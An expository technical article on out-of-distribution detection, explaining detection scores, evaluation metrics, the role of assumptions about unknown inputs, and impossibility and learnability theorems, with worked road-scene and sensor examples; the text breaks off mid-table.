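# Out-of-distribution detection and the problem of unknown inputs: can the unknowns be listed in advance?

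## What the detector has to do, and where the unknowns enter

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that do not come from the source of its training data. Most models rest on a closed-world assumption that later inputs will come from the same source as the training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), together called "the unknowns" here. A detector decides, for each input, whether to let the model answer or to hold the input back, for instance by passing it to a person. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and treat several other problems, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition, as closely related.

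The developer has to build the detector before anyone knows what the unknowns will be. Some researchers conclude that only the known data can legitimately be used to build it. Others reply that no detector can work without some assumption about the unknowns, and that the developer should state it.

### A cow on the road

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on road scenes with three classes: cars, trucks and pedestrians. The classifier is then given a scene with a cow in it. The example comes from a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Sharon Li, *Uncovering the unknowns of deep neural networks*. She ran a photograph containing a cow through a driving model that had not been trained on cows, and the model made an overconfident prediction. In a similar case, a model classified a deer as a pedestrian.

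For each image, a classifier computes one raw output per class, say 5 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising $e$ to each output and dividing each result by their total. Here car gets about 98%. The three shares must add up to 100% whatever the image contains, so even for a picture of a cow, the classifier divides the full 100% among car, truck and pedestrian.

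To turn this model into a detector, the developer needs a score and a threshold. The score measures how suspicious an input looks. A simple choice is one minus the largest softmax share, which is about 0.02 for the image above. If the score exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the input instead of letting the model classify it. None of this requires retraining, which is convenient for a model already in use.

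### Two errors and two measures

A detector can err by flagging an in-distribution input (a false alarm) or by accepting an out-of-distribution input (a missed detection). Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, so researchers measure performance either at a threshold set by a rule or averaged over all thresholds.

Take twenty ordinary road frames. Eighteen get a suspicion score of 0.1, one gets 0.3 and one gets 0.6. Five further frames show animals, and these get 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the detector flags everything above 0.3, it accepts nineteen of the twenty ordinary frames, or 95%. It also accepts one of the five animals. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at exactly this setting, where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so here it is 20%. Lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate". The name confuses newcomers, because the "positive"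 verdict is that an input is ID, and a false positive is therefore a missed detection.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, and random guessing gives 50%. The example has 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of an animal frame and an ordinary frame. The animal has the higher score in 96 of them, so the AUROC is 96%, even though the detector lets one animal in five through.

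Now replace the five animal frames with five frames of television static that all score 0.9. The AUROC rises to 100% and the FPR95 falls to zero, although nobody has touched the detector. The formulas show why. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a thesis that Li supervised, writes the two rates, for a score $g$ that is high when an input looks familiar and a threshold $\lambda$, as

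$$\text{TPR} = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[g(x) > \lambda], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}[g(x) > \lambda].$$

The developer can set $\lambda$ from ID data alone by requiring the first rate to be 95%. The second rate depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of the unknowns, so it is undefined until someone specifies that distribution.

Li gives real figures for one such choice. The ID data were CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the unknowns were SVHN, photographs of house numbers. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 48.87%, and the energy score reduced it to 35.67%. Energy is $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the raw output for class $k$. Adding the same amount to every output changes the energy but not the softmax shares. For example, outputs of 5, 1 and 0 give the same shares as outputs of 15, 11 and 10, but their energies are about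 −5 and −15. The energy score still accepted more than a third of the house numbers, although any person could tell them from the objects and animals in CIFAR-10.

### What an unknown can look like

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images, and almost all of them look like static. Realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved region of this space, which researchers call the data manifold. Li places many unknowns on this "complex data manifold", including house numbers. A photograph of a cow on a road also lies on it, and shares its tarmac, daylight and camera with the training images. Learning to reject static would therefore do little to help a car's detector flag the cow as unknown.

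Unknowns also differ in what has changed. The cow is an example of semantic shift, where the input is a new kind of thing. For a model trained in summer, a truck under snow is an example of covariate shift, where a known kind of thing looks different. Yang and colleagues report that mainstream work tries to detect only semantic shift, since a good classifier ought to recognise the snowy truck and flagging it would be a failure. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Their survey therefore also defines OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so what counts as unknown depends partly on the system's purpose. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, make a similar point against tests that simply treat a different dataset as OOD. They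 argue that the unknowns of practical interest are those that differ in meaning, for a context that somebody has specified. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some researchers reserve the term OOD for entirely new classes while others include changes of style or domain.

Unknowns also vary in how much they differ from the ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) calls an input near-OOD if it comes from the same domain as the ID data but belongs to a different class, and far-OOD if it comes from a different domain. For the road classifier, a cow is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of similarity that "near" combines, similarity of appearance and similarity of meaning. A statue of a man may look just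 like a pedestrian but differs in meaning, because it will never step off the kerb.

The line between ID and OOD is blurred in places. For example, a person pushing a bicycle, a person on a mobility scooter and a person on a moped are progressively less like pedestrians, but there is no clear point where the category ends. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare such cases to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of which grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. Their benchmark sorts test images by degree of shift, whereas most benchmarks sort them by whether the label is new.

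### Listing, sampling and describing

Li names the lack of supervision from unknowns as the first difficulty in training. Developers cannot anticipate where OOD inputs will appear, because there is "a massive space of unknowns", above all in high dimensions. One might expect the conclusion that training should ignore them. Li concludes the opposite. Scores computed on a finished network are not enough, in Li's view, because ordinary training rewards accuracy on known classes and leaves the boundary between them free to run on into regions where no training data lie. Training therefore needs an added term for the unknowns. Du writes the general form as

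$$\min\; R_{\text{accuracy}} + \alpha \, R_{\text{reliability}},$$

where the first term penalises mistakes on known classes, the second penalises failure to tell ID from OOD, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In Li's version the second term pushes energy down on ID inputs and up on OOD inputs, and the FPR95 fell to about 1%. But the second term needs OOD examples to work on, and the developer has to collect them or invent them.

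According to the same talk, nobody can anticipate the unknowns, but training must account for them. These claims are compatible because "enumerating the unknowns" can mean several things.

Listing means naming every kind of unknown in advance (cow, deer, moose, helicopter and so on). The space is too large for this, and hardly anyone defends it. Sampling means collecting some examples and hoping that the detector generalises from them. The size of the space alone doesn't rule out sampling, since a pollster can survey a country without interviewing everyone. But the pollster can draw at random from the population in question, and nobody can draw at random from inputs that have yet to turn up. An objection to sampling has to concern how well the examples represent the rest, or what they cost. Du argues that the space of potential OOD data is so large that collecting labelled examples becomes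 expensive.

Describing the unknowns means stating a property that they all share. A description can cover an infinite set in a few words, as "every whole number above ten" does. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes far-OOD inputs by requiring the support of the OOD distribution (the region where its probability lies) to be at least some minimum distance from the support of the ID distribution. We can write this description without having thought of any particular unknown input. But it may be false of the inputs that actually arrive, especially near-OOD inputs, which may lie closer than the minimum distance.

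### Why "everything else" is not yet a distribution

Defining the unknowns as everything that is not ID does not avoid the choice, because the standard definition of OOD is loose. It counts data as OOD if their distribution differs from the training distribution. If trucks make up 10% of the training frames and 11% of next month's frames, the distribution has changed even though no single frame is odd. Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*. They argue that its ambiguity creates a risk, since people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

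Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings in its place. Road scenes offer a natural illustration of each:

- Transformed distributions: the training footage with blur or fog added.
- Related distributions: footage from another city.
- Complement distributions: whatever the ID data leave out, cows included.
- Synthetic distributions: images that somebody has made artificially.

A detector that does well on one of these may do badly on another. For the first two, a developer may not want a detector at all, just a classifier that still works.

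The complement is the meaning closest to "everything else", but it is only a set of inputs. A distribution also needs weights that say how often each input turns up, and a detector's miss rate can depend entirely on those weights, even when every input comes from the complement. If the road detector accepts some cow frames and flags all static, for example, it misses 100% of the unknowns when all the weight is on those cow frames and none when all the weight is on static.

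Weighting all possible inputs equally is not a neutral solution. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space of inputs, and although one exists over small digital images, nearly every draw from it is static. Equal weighting also depends on how the inputs are measured, since a distribution that is uniform over brightness is not uniform over the logarithm of brightness. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) treats the distribution as an explicit choice. The developer picks a density $p^{\text{anom}}$ for anomalies and flags an input when the ratio $p/p^{\text{anom}}$ is low, where $p$ is the density of the normal data. On this account, choosing $p^{\text{anom}}$ is much the same as choosing a representation of the data.

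Even what counts as "else" is unsettled. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that a distribution can be cut in infinitely many ways so that 95% of its probability counts as normal. With a bell curve, one can discard both tails, only one tail, or a thin slice around the mean. The 95% requirement allows even the last option, though it seems perverse.

The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, leaves the same freedom. A distribution counts as OOD if its samples have vanishingly small density under the joint ID distribution of inputs and labels, as images of cars do when the ID dataset contains only animals. A developer can use this definition to check whether a proposed distribution of unknowns qualifies, but a great many do, and the definition does not specify which to use.

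### Where the developer has to choose

Unknowns can enter the work at training, at tuning and at testing.

During training, the developer may add collected OOD examples to the ID data, a practice known as outlier exposure. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) says that the choice of examples depends heavily on whether they can represent all other possible OOD data. Many earlier projects used TinyImages, a huge and varied collection that its owners have since withdrawn on ethical grounds. A collection that broad will probably overlap with the ID classes, so it needs careful cleaning each time. The paper uses a much smaller set of textures instead.

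The choice made during tuning is easier to overlook. Detectors have settings, such as the size of a small change that some methods make to each input before scoring it. A developer who tries ten values and keeps the one that best separates road scenes from animal pictures has let the animal pictures shape the detector, even if the network never trained on them. Yang and colleagues mention Generalized ODIN, which avoids this by choosing such settings using only ID data. OD-test, an evaluation scheme presented by the Canadian research institute Amii, uses three datasets so that the outliers available during development differ from those in the final test. Amii warns that results can look too optimistic with only two datasets.

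Testing a detector requires choosing a distribution of unknown inputs, $P_{\text{out}}$, because the missed-detection rate depends on it. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that the field has no clear definition of a good OOD dataset and that the best methods already score almost perfectly on the usual ones. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) warns that if benchmarks contain only one kind of shift, pursuing high scores will lead researchers to produce detectors specialised in inputs they already expect.

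### The two positions

*A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation (2023)* argues on principle for training only on known data. It defines OOD data as unknown before deployment and holds that ID and OOD data must always be kept separate, which rules out any predetermined set of OOD training examples. Open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label known classes and reject new ones, has a similar rule. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers in that field discourage extra training data because they want a theoretical bound on the risk from unknown classes. There is also a practical concern that a detector trained on one collection of outliers may learn to recognise that collection and little else.

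On the other side, *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives the example of a dataset with one dense cluster and a scatter of isolated points. The anomalies could be the isolated points or, equally, the cluster, if one fault keeps producing the same reading. The data alone can't show which, so the developer needs a prior assumption about how anomalies are distributed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more specifically to detectors built on ordinary classifiers, because a network trained only to tell cars from trucks has not been trained to recognize that a cow is neither. Proofs that no detector works against every possible unknown also support this side.

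Li and Du fit neither camp neatly. They agree that there are too many unknowns to anticipate, but they still want training to include something that stands in for them. *A Metacognitive Approach* is closer to them than its principle suggests, since it blurs objects in its own ID images and trains on the blurred patches as if they were OOD. Its defenders can say that this respects the separation because the patches come entirely from known data. A critic can object that using blur to model the unknown already assumes something about what the unknown looks like, and ask how anyone would find out whether the assumption is a good one.

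## Proofs that no detector works against every unknown

A developer might have 50,000 training images out of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible small colour images, and the detector has to give a verdict on all the others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) counts the rules that the training examples leave possible. If a rule assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and the correct values have been observed for $m$ of them, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the observations. A detector either accepts or flags each input, so $k = 2$.

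If there are eight possible inputs and three appeared in training, a good detector accepts those three. That leaves $2^5 = 32$ possible rules for accepting or flagging the other five. For any given unseen input, 16 of these rules flag it and 16 accept it. The rules are still split evenly if there are $10^{7398}$ possible inputs instead of eight. Someone who finds all the fitting rules equally credible has therefore learnt nothing about the unseen inputs. Mathematicians call such results no-free-lunch theorems. The paper traces them to David Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

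### Size is not the obstacle

The size of the exponent doesn't matter, because a short description can cover any number of cases. For example, a crude check on whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours would reject nearly all possible images. The even split also doesn't depend on having many inputs, since it appeared with only eight.

The problem comes from giving every rule equal credence, which leaves nothing to connect unseen inputs to seen ones. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes this as a world where each input's label is independent of every other and the truth is an incompressible lookup table. Even predicting labels between two known points is impossible there, though the paper adds that no real machine-learning problem is like that. If we assume that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, the training data carry information about other inputs.

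Such an assumption may still not be enough. The same paper considers pairs of processes that are both smooth and simple but hard to tell apart on ID data, and proves a limit on how often any selection method that uses only ID data can pick the right one. The paper deals with prediction, but a detector faces a similar problem. If similar frames should get similar verdicts, a frame almost identical to a training frame is probably fine. But this doesn't settle the verdict on the frame with the cow, because only part of that frame resembles the training frames.

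### The best detector changes with the unknowns

Suppose that a developer knows the ID distribution exactly, with density $p_{\text{in}}$, and also knows the density of the unknowns, $p_{\text{out}}$. Flagging a small patch of inputs around $x$ adds $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ times the size of the patch to the false alarms, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ times its size to the detections. With a fixed budget of false alarms, the developer should start with the patches that give the most detections per false alarm. Those have the highest ratio

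$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The developer continues down the ranking until the budget runs out, and the result is a threshold on $r(x)$.

If a detector flags inputs where the ratio of the unknowns' density $p_{\text{out}}$ to the ID density exceeds a threshold, no other detector with the same false-alarm rate detects more unknowns. Let $A$ be the region it flags and $B$ the region flagged by another detector with the same false-alarm rate. Because the rates are equal, the part of $A$ outside $B$ has the same ID probability as the part of $B$ outside $A$. The ratio is above the threshold throughout the first part and at or below it throughout the second, so the first part contains at least as much of the unknowns' probability. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). It means that the best detector depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, which the developer doesn't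 know.

Suppose the known data are sensor readings that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $N(0,1)$, and we allow 5% false alarms. If the unknowns follow $N(2,1)$, the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so the best detector flags every reading above 1.645. If the unknowns are equally likely to lie around 2 or around −2, the best detector flags both tails. If the unknowns come from a sensor stuck near its average, with readings clustered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best detector flags the centre, where known readings are most concentrated. The table gives the share of each kind of unknown that each detector catches.

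| What the detector flags | $N(2,1)$ | $N(-2,1)$ | Narrow cluster at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | almost none |
| Readings above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% | almost none |
| Readings between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |
| A random 5% of readings | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The detector in the last row ignores its input, and every other detector does worse than it in at least one column. More training data would not change any of these figures, because the developer already knows the ID distribution perfectly.

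### A proof that covers every score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee a result better than chance without an assumption about which unknowns matter. The proof assumes only that the score sometimes gives different inputs the same value. Practical scores do, if only because a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values and there are far more possible images.

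Suppose the known road frames are 30% empty road, 30% heavy traffic, 20% junctions and 20% tunnels. A detector gives empty road and heavy traffic a suspicion score of 0.1, junctions 0.2 and tunnels 0.3. Now suppose the new frames are 60% empty road, 20% junctions and 20% tunnels, with no heavy traffic. The distribution is different, but 60% of frames still score 0.1, 20% score 0.2 and 20% score 0.3. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of new frames as of known ones, so its AUROC is 50%.

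The general proof repeats this move. Among the inputs that share a score, choose a set that contains some but not all of their probability. Multiply the probability of the chosen inputs by a factor between 0 and 1, then scale up everything at that score until the total is back where it was. Do this wherever different inputs share a score. The new distribution $Q$ differs from the ID distribution $P$, because the chosen inputs have become rarer. The scores $\varphi(x)$ have the same distribution as before, so for any set $F$ of scores that the detector flags,

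$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[\varphi(x) \in F] = \Pr_{x \sim P}[\varphi(x) \in F].$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. If the two are equal at every threshold, the detector does no better than random guessing.

The proof applies however the score was built, so it covers a detector trained on a million collected outliers as well as one built from ID data alone. It therefore shows that a developer needs some assumption, but gives no reason to prefer collected examples to a written description.

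A score with a different value for every input would escape this argument, but Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, have a shorter one that applies to the verdict itself. If known and unknown inputs are equally common, the detector's error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P_{\text{in}}(\text{flag}) - P_{\text{out}}(\text{flag})\big).$$

If all the unknowns are among the inputs that the detector accepts, the last term is zero and the error rate is at least 50%. A detector can avoid this only by accepting nothing, which would make it useless.

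These examples are arguably not unknowns. In the road example, the "unknown" frames are familiar frames in new proportions, and no developer would want a detector to flag them. The general construction has the same weakness, because $Q$ has the same support as $P$. A second example from Zhang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. The known data form a round bell curve on a plane, and the score is the logarithm of the density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Each unknown is an ordinary point moved around the centre, at the same distance, until it lies on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Since the distances don't change, the density score does no better than chance. Yet a detector that flagged points on the diagonal would catch every one of these unknowns with practically no false alarms, because a continuous distribution gives a line zero probability.

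### Why a perfect model of the known data does not help

A natural way to avoid assumptions is to train a generative model (a network that learns the distribution of its training set) on the known data and flag inputs to which it assigns low density. Generative models of CIFAR-10 have sometimes assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and some researchers attribute this to inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model would not solve the problem.

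Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on the coordinates. If somebody re-expresses a reading $x$ as $z = f(x)$, where $f$ is reversible, the density becomes

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Stretching the scale around a reading lowers the density there, although $z$ carries the same information as $x$. Le Lan and Dinh hold that an object's status as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent encodings is used, but density does depend on the encoding. For example, let $z$ be the share of the known data that lies below $x$. Then $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and every reading has density 1, so density cannot rank the readings. More generally, for any positive continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive minimum, the coordinate $z = \int p_X(t)/s(t)\,dt$ gives each point a density of exactly $s(x)$. A change of coordinates can therefore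 produce any such ranking, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, it can even make an ordinary point and an outlier swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same.

Such coordinates can arise without anyone choosing them, because pixel values are already the product of sensors, lenses and image processing that nobody designed for spotting anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, which occupy 1,000 units of colour space, and about one in a thousand is white, in a region of a single unit. Black and white pixels then have the same density, about 0.001, although black is a thousand times as common. A dark shade of grey has density 0.0001. A detector using the true density would still flag the grey, which is barely distinguishable from black, and accept the white pixels, which any viewer would notice.

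Some researchers also flag inputs of unusually high density, accepting only the "typical set" of inputs whose log-density is close to the average. This method also fails in the uniform coordinates, where every input has the same density. Zhang and colleagues also find the choice of set arbitrary. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set leaves it out because it contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability cannot be the reason for preferring the typical set.

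A more accurate density model can make a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues took a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the source of the ID data, which gave them the true density. They then partly trained a second model on 40,000 samples from the first, and used photographs of celebrities as the unknowns. The true density had an AUROC of 96%, while the second model had an AUROC of 98% despite fitting the ID data less well. Its errors happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the ID images. In general, a wrong model detects unknowns better than the true one whenever its errors bring it closer to the ratio $r(x)$.

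The ratio also stays the same when the coordinates change, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both densities and cancels. But computing the ratio requires a density for the unknowns, which Le Lan and Dinh want developers to choose openly.

Zhang and colleagues instead blame the models for the failures with house numbers. They think it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, however many images one drew. The true density of a house number would then be zero, no change of coordinates could raise it, and a perfect density model would detect it. Le Lan and Dinh accept the mathematics but reply that any Gaussian noise in either dataset, however slight, makes its density positive everywhere, and that nobody knows whether anomalies in general lie outside the support of the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues themselves call their assumption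 untestable.

### When the known and the unknown overlap

If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a detector that accepts the support of the ID data and flags everything else is right for every $p_{\text{out}}$. Seleznova and colleagues recommend defining the task this way. They find it odd that, under the ratio rule, the verdict on an image can change with $p_{\text{out}}$ even though the model's ability to classify that image has not changed. But a developer has only a finite sample of the ID data and has to infer the rest of the support from it.

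In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Sharon Li and colleagues (2024) ask when OOD detection can be learned. They call it learnable if one algorithm, given enough ID data, can bring its expected error as close as desired to the best its class of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

They first consider all possible pairs, including those that overlap. A statue of a man and a man standing still might produce the same image. If statues are rare, the detector makes fewer errors by accepting that image, and if they are common, by flagging it. The ID data contain no information about how common statues will be. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that learnability requires. Let $u$ be the share of unknowns among the inputs, which nobody knows in advance, and let $R$ be the error rate of a rule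 $h$. Then for every $u$,

$$\inf_h R^{u}(h) = (1-u)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + u\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Accepting every input brings the ID error to zero, and flagging every input brings the OOD error to zero, so the right side is zero. When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, no single rule brings both errors to zero, so the left side is positive. The condition therefore fails, and detection is not learnable.

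Fang and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains with AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on $u$. The sensor readings illustrate why. Ranking readings by $x$ gives an AUROC of 92% against unknowns around 2, and ranking them by $-x$ gives the same against unknowns around −2. Against an even mixture of the two, the best ranking uses the distance from zero and gets only 86%. The algorithm receives the same $N(0,1)$ data in all three cases and must produce one ranking, but no ranking is best in all three.

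### When they never overlap

Ruling out overlap between known and unknown inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. The theory of ordinary classification uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can divide in every possible way. A class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in the ordinary sense, and the VC dimension of neural networks is generally finite. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for any class with a finite VC dimension that can flag any given point and whose rules can accept unlimited numbers of points.

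For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection across all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. In the simplest case, with a single known class, the rules available to the developer must then include almost every possible division of the images into known and unknown. Writing down one arbitrary division would take about $10^{7398}$ bits. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal algorithm and that different situations need different ones.

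Perhaps the fault lies with limited classes of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the limit and let the detector accept any set of inputs whatever. They still prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the learner will draw 100 training samples. An adversary prepares 300 points, secretly makes 200 of them known and 100 unknown, and gives the points within each group equal probability. The learner sees at most 100 of the known points. Among the points it hasn't seen, at least 100 are known and exactly 100 are unknown, with nothing to distinguish them. If it accepts them all, it misses every unknown, and its error is $u$. If it flags them all, it flags at least half of the known data, and its error is at least $(1-u)/2$. Mixed strategies do no better, so the expected error on some choice by the adversary is at least

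$$\min\{u,\ (1-u)/2\}.$$

When 20% of inputs are unknown, this bound is 20%, the same error as a detector that never flags anything. A million samples would not help, because the adversary could prepare three million points. The theorem applies whenever the possibilities considered allow every such division of arbitrarily many points. This condition holds even if every unknown must lie a minimum distance from the known data, because the adversary can space the points out along an endless line.

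That theorem requires the learner to fix the number of samples in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a more lenient standard, under which the learner can take as many samples as the particular distribution requires. A minimum distance is then enough to make detection possible, but a lack of overlap alone is not.

The proof puts the unknowns in a gap so narrow that the learner's samples will probably miss it. Let the known readings be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner stops after 50,000 samples. In a second world, the known readings have a gap one five-millionth wide, and the missing probability sits at the reading 3 instead. All the unknowns sit at one point $y$ inside the gap, so known and unknown do not overlap. The chance that any of the 50,000 samples from the first world lands in the gap is at most 1%. The learner therefore almost always gets the same data in both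 worlds and builds the same detector.

If that detector accepts $y$, it misses every unknown in the second world. To keep its expected error there at or below $\lambda$, it can accept $y$ with a probability of at most about $\lambda/u$. But the gap could have been anywhere between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies to every point. On average, then, the detector flags a share of at least $1 - \lambda/u$ of the interval, and in the first world all of these are false alarms. This gives

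$$\lambda \ge (1-u)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{u}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda \ge u(1-u).$$

The approximation becomes exact as the gap shrinks. When 10% of inputs are unknown, the expected error is at least 9% in at least one of the two worlds, which is only slightly better than the 10% error from never flagging anything.

The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They proposed that detection is learnable if the class of rules is learnable in the ordinary sense and, for each pair of distributions, contains a rule that nearly minimises both kinds of error. In the counterexample, each rule accepts the whole interval except for one point. Detection is not learnable with this class, even though its VC dimension is 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be.

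Garov and Chaudhuri show that assuming the known region is convex does not guarantee a working detector either. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This assumption is enough in one dimension but not in two or more. If nearly all the known data lie on the rim of a disc, a polygon joining any finite number of samples leaves nearly all the known data outside it. The detector has no way to determine which of the slivers between the polygon and the rim are safe to accept.

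### What the worst case leaves open

In all these proofs, somebody fixes the detector or the learning method first and then looks for unknowns that defeat it. It follows that every road detector has a blind spot, but not that cows are in it. Animals do not wander onto roads because a detector happens to accept them, and few real unknowns sit in a gap one five-millionth wide. Garov and Chaudhuri make this point themselves. They suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and they expect that a theory of average cases would give more positive results. (The worst case is more realistic where an attacker can study the detector and choose the inputs.)

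*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports a similar objection to the no-free-lunch theorem for ordinary classification. Critics point out that the theorem's worst case spreads the inputs evenly over the whole space, which real data are unlikely to do. The paper confirms that the original theorem does not hold for data with low Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. But it also proves a version of the theorem for uneven distributions, so a different limit still applies when the data are concentrated.

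An average-case theory of detection would need to specify what it averages over. Averaging over all possible rules with equal weight brings back the even split from the eight inputs. Any other weighting assumes that some unknowns are more likely than others. That assumption may be a good one. For example, a developer who has watched a thousand hours of road footage has reason to expect more cows than static, but the evidence for this comes from knowledge of roads, and no theorem can supply it.

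Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest letting a detector examine batches of unlabelled inputs after deployment, for example to estimate how common the unknowns are. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on what such data can reveal. If suspicious scores become more frequent, a detector without labels cannot tell whether the known data have drifted or unknowns have arrived that resemble the most unusual known inputs.

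If 10% of inputs are such unknowns and the developer permits 5% false alarms, the detector should flag the 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5% of all inputs. If the known data have only drifted, it may flag at most 5% of all inputs. To stay within the false-alarm limit in both cases, it can flag only about a third of the suspicious inputs (5 out of 14.5), even when most of them are unknowns. In general, this share is $a/(u + a(1-u))$, where $a$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $u$ is the fraction of inputs that are unknowns. A detector that flags a larger share can't guarantee the false-alarm limit. To do better, the developer has to label some of the new inputs or make an assumption about how the known data can drift.

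## Proofs of which assumptions are enough

The impossibility theorems apply when the unknowns can be almost anything. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that several restrictions on what the unknowns can be are enough to make detection learnable, and none requires the developer to name any kind of unknown.

### Accepting only what no unknown could produce

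Most of their positive results use one procedure. The developer states which pairs of ID and OOD distributions are possible, collects a set $S$ of ID samples, and discards every pair that could not have produced those samples. The detector then accepts an input only if none of the remaining OOD distributions could produce it:

$$\text{accepted region} = \bigcap_{S \subseteq \text{supp}(P_{\text{in}})} \text{supp}(P_{\text{out}})^{c}.$$

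The intersection runs over the possible pairs, and $c$ marks the complement.

Suppose the known readings so far are 2 and 5, and the developer assumes that every unknown lies more than 1 away from every known reading. The detector accepts everything from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. It flags 3.5, because an unknown could lie there without breaking the assumption.

If the assumption is true, this detector never misses an unknown. Its only errors are false alarms, which the developer can measure on fresh ID data without having seen any unknowns.

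Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if the developer can fix the number of samples in advance, and non-uniformly learnable if it can be learned only when that number may depend on the distribution. The procedure suits the second, more lenient standard because the learner can build a detector, test it on fresh ID data, and keep collecting samples until the false-alarm rate is low enough.

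### A minimum gap

Suppose the known data lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and every unknown is more than 0.1 away from them. In $n$ dimensions, we can divide the cube into $\lceil 10\sqrt{n}\,\rceil^{n}$ cells that measure at most 0.1 from corner to opposite corner. If a cell contains a sample, every point in it is within 0.1 of known data, so the detector accepts the whole cell. False alarms can occur only in cells that contain no sample.

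The chance that a cell with probability $p$ is still empty after $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$. The cell therefore adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the average false-alarm rate, and this contribution is at most $1/(eN)$. With $M$ cells, the average false-alarm rate is at most $M/(eN)$. The table gives the number of samples that brings this bound down to 5%.

| Dimensions | Cells | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 |
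| 2 | 225 | 1,656 |
| 10 | about $10^{15}$ | about $8 \times 10^{15}$ |

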